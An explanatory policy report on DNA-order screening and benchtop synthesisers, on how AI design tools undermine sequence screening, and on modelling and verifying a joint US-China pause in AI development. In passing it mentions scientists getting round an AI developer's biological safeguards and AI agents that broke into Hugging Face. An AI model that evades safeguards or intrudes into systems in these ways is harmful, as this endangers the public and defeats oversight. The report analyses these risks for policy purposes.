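### Screening orders for DNA

The idea of a physical chokepoint in biology is much older, but the control is much less developed. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, showing that people could build a virus without a sample of it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that by the mid-2000s private groups had written software to screen DNA orders, and some DNA companies used it voluntarily.

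When a customer orders DNA, the company compares the sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff look into who the customer is and what the DNA is for, then fill or refuse the order. Gammack, the DNA company executive who wants Congress to regulate the trade, calls the arrangement largely an honour system.

The American government has never required every seller to screen orders. A framework issued in 2024 tied screening to federal research money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they took much longer. In the meantime, nobody could be sure of the old framework's status, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. In October 2026 companies were still preparing for a stricter standard under the old framework,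 but the promised guidance had not appeared (Ram 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

The replacement came on 5 November. It applies to every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, from a supplier that wants federally funded customers. The supplier must check customers, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will test suppliers and their software by trying to get past them, rather than relying on the companies' assurances. These are improvements, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls the system workable.

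Screening of DNA orders remains voluntary when the buyer has no federal money. The protection it gives depends largely on the weakest seller, because if 19 out of 20 companies check their orders, someone with bad intentions will look for the twentieth. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend the rules to the whole American market, and scientists, security experts and former officials called for compulsory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also supported the idea, which would place little burden on their own companies because DNA sellers would do the screening.

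Support from the sellers also carries a risk. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. For example, large companies that already screen could favour requirements that new competitors can't afford.

### Benchtop machines

A benchtop synthesiser prints DNA in the customer's own laboratory, which researchers like because they don't have to wait for a delivery. But screening depends on customers sending their sequences to an outside company to be checked, and people who own a machine don't need to do that. If officials control only the sale, they can find out who bought a machine but not what it makes over the next ten years.

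The 2024 framework covered sales. The November policy goes further by requiring machines to block any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This moves the check from the seller into the equipment, much as a chip could enforce a limit on training. Like a chip-based limit, it depends on nobody tampering with the machine, and it doesn't cover machines that private buyers get from suppliers outside the scheme or older ones already in laboratories. A government that wants built-in controls does better to require them before the equipment becomes common.

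### When one field undermines or protects another

Screening by resemblance works if a dangerous sequence looks like something in the database. According to the Congressional Research Service, AI design tools can propose sequences that resemble nothing in nature, and NIST has warned that current screening might miss some dangerous ones. Progress in computing therefore weakens the control even if a DNA company's software and staff are as good as they were five years ago.

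Limits on AI training can fail in a similar way. A biological design tool may need far less computation than a general-purpose model, so a threshold suited to chatbots could miss it. For this reason, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than for other models. With algorithms improving 10-fold a year, that margin would be gone in three years. To judge how long a rule will last, a biology regulator has to follow AI research, which few agencies have the staff or authority to do.

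Controls on DNA synthesis can protect against failures in AI safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that working scientists had got round its models' biological safeguards, though it did not accuse them of intending harm. Models that anyone can download may have no effective safeguards. A DNA seller can still refuse an order without knowing which AI model, if any, produced the design. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes synthesis companies as one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and the ability to use it.

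Governments have a chance to stop a dangerous biological design because it does nothing until someone makes it, and many AI-generated designs may fail even then. Cyberattacks and loss of control involve no such step. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need a physical delivery. Against these dangers, governments can rely only on controlling chips and on whatever defences the targets have built, so the erosion of compute thresholds matters more here than it does for engineered viruses.

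Screening could also recover from the problem AI has caused. NIST is developing tests based on what a sequence does, and AI models that predict a protein's function might help screeners recognise unfamiliar threats. Coverage may be the larger difficulty, because about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and an American law can reach them only when they want American customers.

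## Whether the United States and China could pause AI together

Chip controls can delay Chinese developers by months, but the United States would use up that advantage if it slowed its own companies while China's kept going. According to Lawfare, Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses AI to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He is describing the outcome in the two-state payoff table where one side holds back and the other races.

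How soon the two countries could pause together depends on the size of the American lead in AI. In September Trump said it was "at least a year", and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at several months or more. The AI Futures Project estimates 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely.

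### Why a halted leader has more time than its lead suggests

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, explains how a six-month lead can allow a 12-month pause. Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's discoveries. Each month, copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it helps less as the follower gets closer.

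Suppose the leader stops when it is 100 points ahead. In the simplest version of the model, where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the follower catches up like this:

| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Monthly progress from copying | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
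| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower would close the gap in six months if it kept up its starting speed of 16.7 points a month, but it soon runs out of things to copy and has to do the rest itself. In the full model, where research speeds up as chips and AI improve, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

Gan took both the lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement and calculated how much copying would reconcile them, so this isn't independent evidence that the United States would have a year. If China kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months.

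Gan then estimates how much a pause could reduce the risk of catastrophe. The model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses the best human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes a 75% risk if one country races through this period alone. If both countries race, the risk is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader, used for safety research, cuts the risk to 29%, and the same pause by both countries cuts it to 27%. An agreement therefore adds little to a one-year pause, but it makes a longer one possible because neither country falls behind. A joint pause of 24 months leaves a 7% risk, and one of 36 months leaves 2.3%.

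Those results depend heavily on the generous assumption that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. Without it, a 12-month pause by the leading country leaves a 94% risk, and a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% risk.

Some domestic rules even increase the world's risk in the model. A monthly limit on risk, like the one the AI Futures Project suggests, lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% but raises the world's from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader most at the end, when AI is most dangerous, which lets a less careful follower catch up. The AI Futures Project would loosen its limit if China sped up. It also expects an American slowdown to slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

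### What would hold an agreement together

In Gan's worked example of an agreement, each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country secretly resumes development (a "breakout") and its rival doesn't respond in time, the first scores 3.2 and the rival scores 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme, which brings both scores back to 1. If the chance of discovery is 32%, a country that cheats can expect a score of 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Inspectors could therefore miss two breakouts in three and cheating would still have a lower expected score than complying. A government that feared a single breakout would be catastrophic would want a much higher chance of discovery.

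Inspectors have to find the breakout within the response window, the time a country has to act before its rival's advance becomes decisive. Gan sets this window equal to the time the follower needs to catch up, which starts at 12 months. If the window halves, monitoring has to be twice as intense to have the same chance of finding the breakout, which doubles its cost in the model.

The window shrinks even if both countries comply. Companies keep installing chips during the pause to serve their customers, and Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. The leader's best model stays the same, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips to cover the same distance.

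| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Score after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing has a score of 1, so the agreement is worth keeping until month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the leader restarts on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months on the first day, so they never agree.

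All these inputs are assumptions, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values a country puts on survival and on control of the technology. Among the physical and strategic inputs that Gan varied one at a time, the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring moved the date most. Changes to the two countries matter too:

| Change to the example | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
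| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| The leader needs a month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control after a race, not half | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

The example also assumes that governments see a moderate danger, with a 40% risk if both race. If they put that risk at 80%, as the rest of the paper does, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible until about six months of safety research had made racing safer, and cooperation would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the risk at full speed is only 25%, the countries have so little to gain from a pause that cooperation ends almost at once.

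It is also unclear whether a breakout would be decisive. In the model, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would fall behind but still finish first, because a follower that takes the lead has nobody left to copy. If finishing first matters most, the follower has much less reason to cheat. However, Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the risk that inspections might expose military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

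The dates are therefore not forecasts. The finding that a pause gets harder to police each month that chips accumulate is more durable, and it means negotiators would need checks that tighten over time, a limit on new chips or an early restart date. Better security at American companies would also help by slowing copying. Halving the rate at which the follower copies adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, about twice as much as halving the growth of its research capacity.

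### Plan A and a five-year pause

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for such an agreement. It presents its proposal, Plan A, as an imagined history in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries follow their own interests. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

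Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the agreement is meant to work when neither side trusts the other. The governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can audit. Companies then keep developing AI under a ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. During the pause, expert-level AI systems work on alignment inside guarded sites. China has a reason to accept because it is behind and the agreement would hold both countries to the same level.

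The plan doesn't make the pause permanent because it assumes that any agreement will eventually break down. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Training also requires less computing power over time, so a dangerous system might eventually need only a few scattered machines.

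A five-year pause would last more than three times as long as cooperation does in Gan's main example. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about how much a cheating country can hide. Gan's follower secretly resumes its entire programme, whereas a country cheating under Plan A has only the chips that inspectors missed. In Gan's formulas, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a country that hid 1.5% of its chips could work at about 12% of its normal speed. If it hid 10%, it could work at about 32%. A five-year pause therefore looks much more plausible if the 98.5% estimate is right. But Plan A also keeps the two countries level, so a country that cheated would move ahead without first having to catch up.

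A five-year pause would outlast a four-year presidential term, and the whole agreement would have to survive at least the elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had a one-in-four chance of producing a president who withdrew, the agreement would have a 56% chance of surviving both. A president could complete an 18.9-month pause within one term by starting it in the first 29 months. Trump has about 25 months left, so he still has time to do this. Even a short pause carries an electoral risk, because voters would still remember its drawbacks at the next election.

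China's leaders could also change their minds, even though they don't face competitive elections. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can reveal whether a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He adds that both sides would still have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and whoever settles disputes. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan details monitoring but includes no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap because the two rivals would have to agree on when to raise the ceiling and whether AI had become safe enough to resume.

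### How each side could check the other

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed the methods available to two states that expect each other to cheat. The main ones differ greatly in how ready they are:

| Method | What it involves | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | Each state lists its chips, and inspectors count them | Inspectors could start now; chips that report their own location need better protection from tampering |
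| Inspected data centres | Visits, and cameras that show whether chips leave | Ready if states grant access |
| Workload checks | Confirming that chips do the work their owner declared | Mostly needs years of development |
| Intelligence | Searching for secret sites and purchases | In use, but likely to miss small, scattered sites |
| Interviews | Questioning staff and protecting whistleblowers | Ready, if staff can speak safely |

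Counting chips is easier than finding out what they are used for. A data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether the results match. But the record has to be almost complete. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100 chips and can account for 95% of their time. The missing 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 46 days. To rule out such a run over a year, the site would have to account for about 99.4% of its computing.

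Rerunning jobs also requires a data centre that both governments trust with their companies' code, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to achieve. They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry answers to users, but not the constant exchange of results that large training runs need. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, an approach similar to the sensor at the Soviet missile factory.

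Another option is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip to check what the chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The cost seems modest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the initial hardware for Plan A at under $10 billion and estimated that the plan would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If these estimates are right, getting access to the chips is a bigger obstacle than paying for the hardware.

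Estimates of how long the full system would take to build range from one or two years, in Astral Codex Ten, to "a few years" of serious effort for rules on data centres, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Both count from when serious work begins, so waiting doesn't shorten them. Governments that needed a pause before the system was ready would have to use cruder methods. The AI Futures Project thinks each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time, which would hurt far more voters and businesses than a ban on training new models. Preparing early is therefore valuable even to a government that hopes never to pause.

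Interviews may be the most useful verification method already available. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik told Western governments more about the Soviet biological weapons programme than satellites had. A secret AI project would also need skilled people, any of whom might talk. But a state determined to cheat could choose who meets the inspectors and threaten those who do.

### What the two governments have agreed

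The United States and China have not negotiated a pause. Their written agreements on AI are narrow, and their broader agreements exist mainly in officials' statements.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' written accounts included this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that Washington had issued no similar statement.

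Washington endorsed the idea when Xi visited in September. Before the talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the countries notify each other of problems. Trump then posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, and Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain "under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

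The United States and China set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same two points in *Urgent* (2026). But the fact sheet doesn't specify who will run the channel, how it will work or which incidents it will cover, as Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) points out. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

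The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not describe the guardrails or say when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was still a marked change from September, when he had ruled out new limits.

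Bessent was more specific on television, where he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding. Checking it would be extremely hard because inspectors would have to see how each army makes decisions.

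### What China objects to

China has publicly objected to American restrictions more than to caution about AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would make AI "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and called for a global framework to govern AI (Cairns, 2025, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*). He spoke more than a year before Amodei asked for a slower pace, so he was not replying to American calls for a slowdown. But the same complaint would apply to any slowdown that kept chip controls in place and left China permanently second.

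Gan's example shows why that complaint matters to an agreement. A pause that stops both countries where they are also preserves the American lead, and a follower that expects a small share of the benefits has more reason to cheat. Chip controls give the United States longer to respond to a breakout, but they also make an American offer to pause look like another attempt to hold China back. Plan A tries to solve this by offering China equality. Trump has so far rejected that approach, saying in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

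Brookings says Chinese policymakers care less about building a system with general human-level abilities than about using AI in factories, hospitals and government. If so, pausing frontier development while letting companies keep using existing models would take less away from China than from the American companies trying to build superintelligence. Chinese leaders might still fear that the United States would cheat, since it has more chips and better models.

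The dialogue could prepare both sides for an agreement without committing them to one. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use it to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying limits. Officials could begin by deciding which incidents to report and who will answer when the other side calls. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents are expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.
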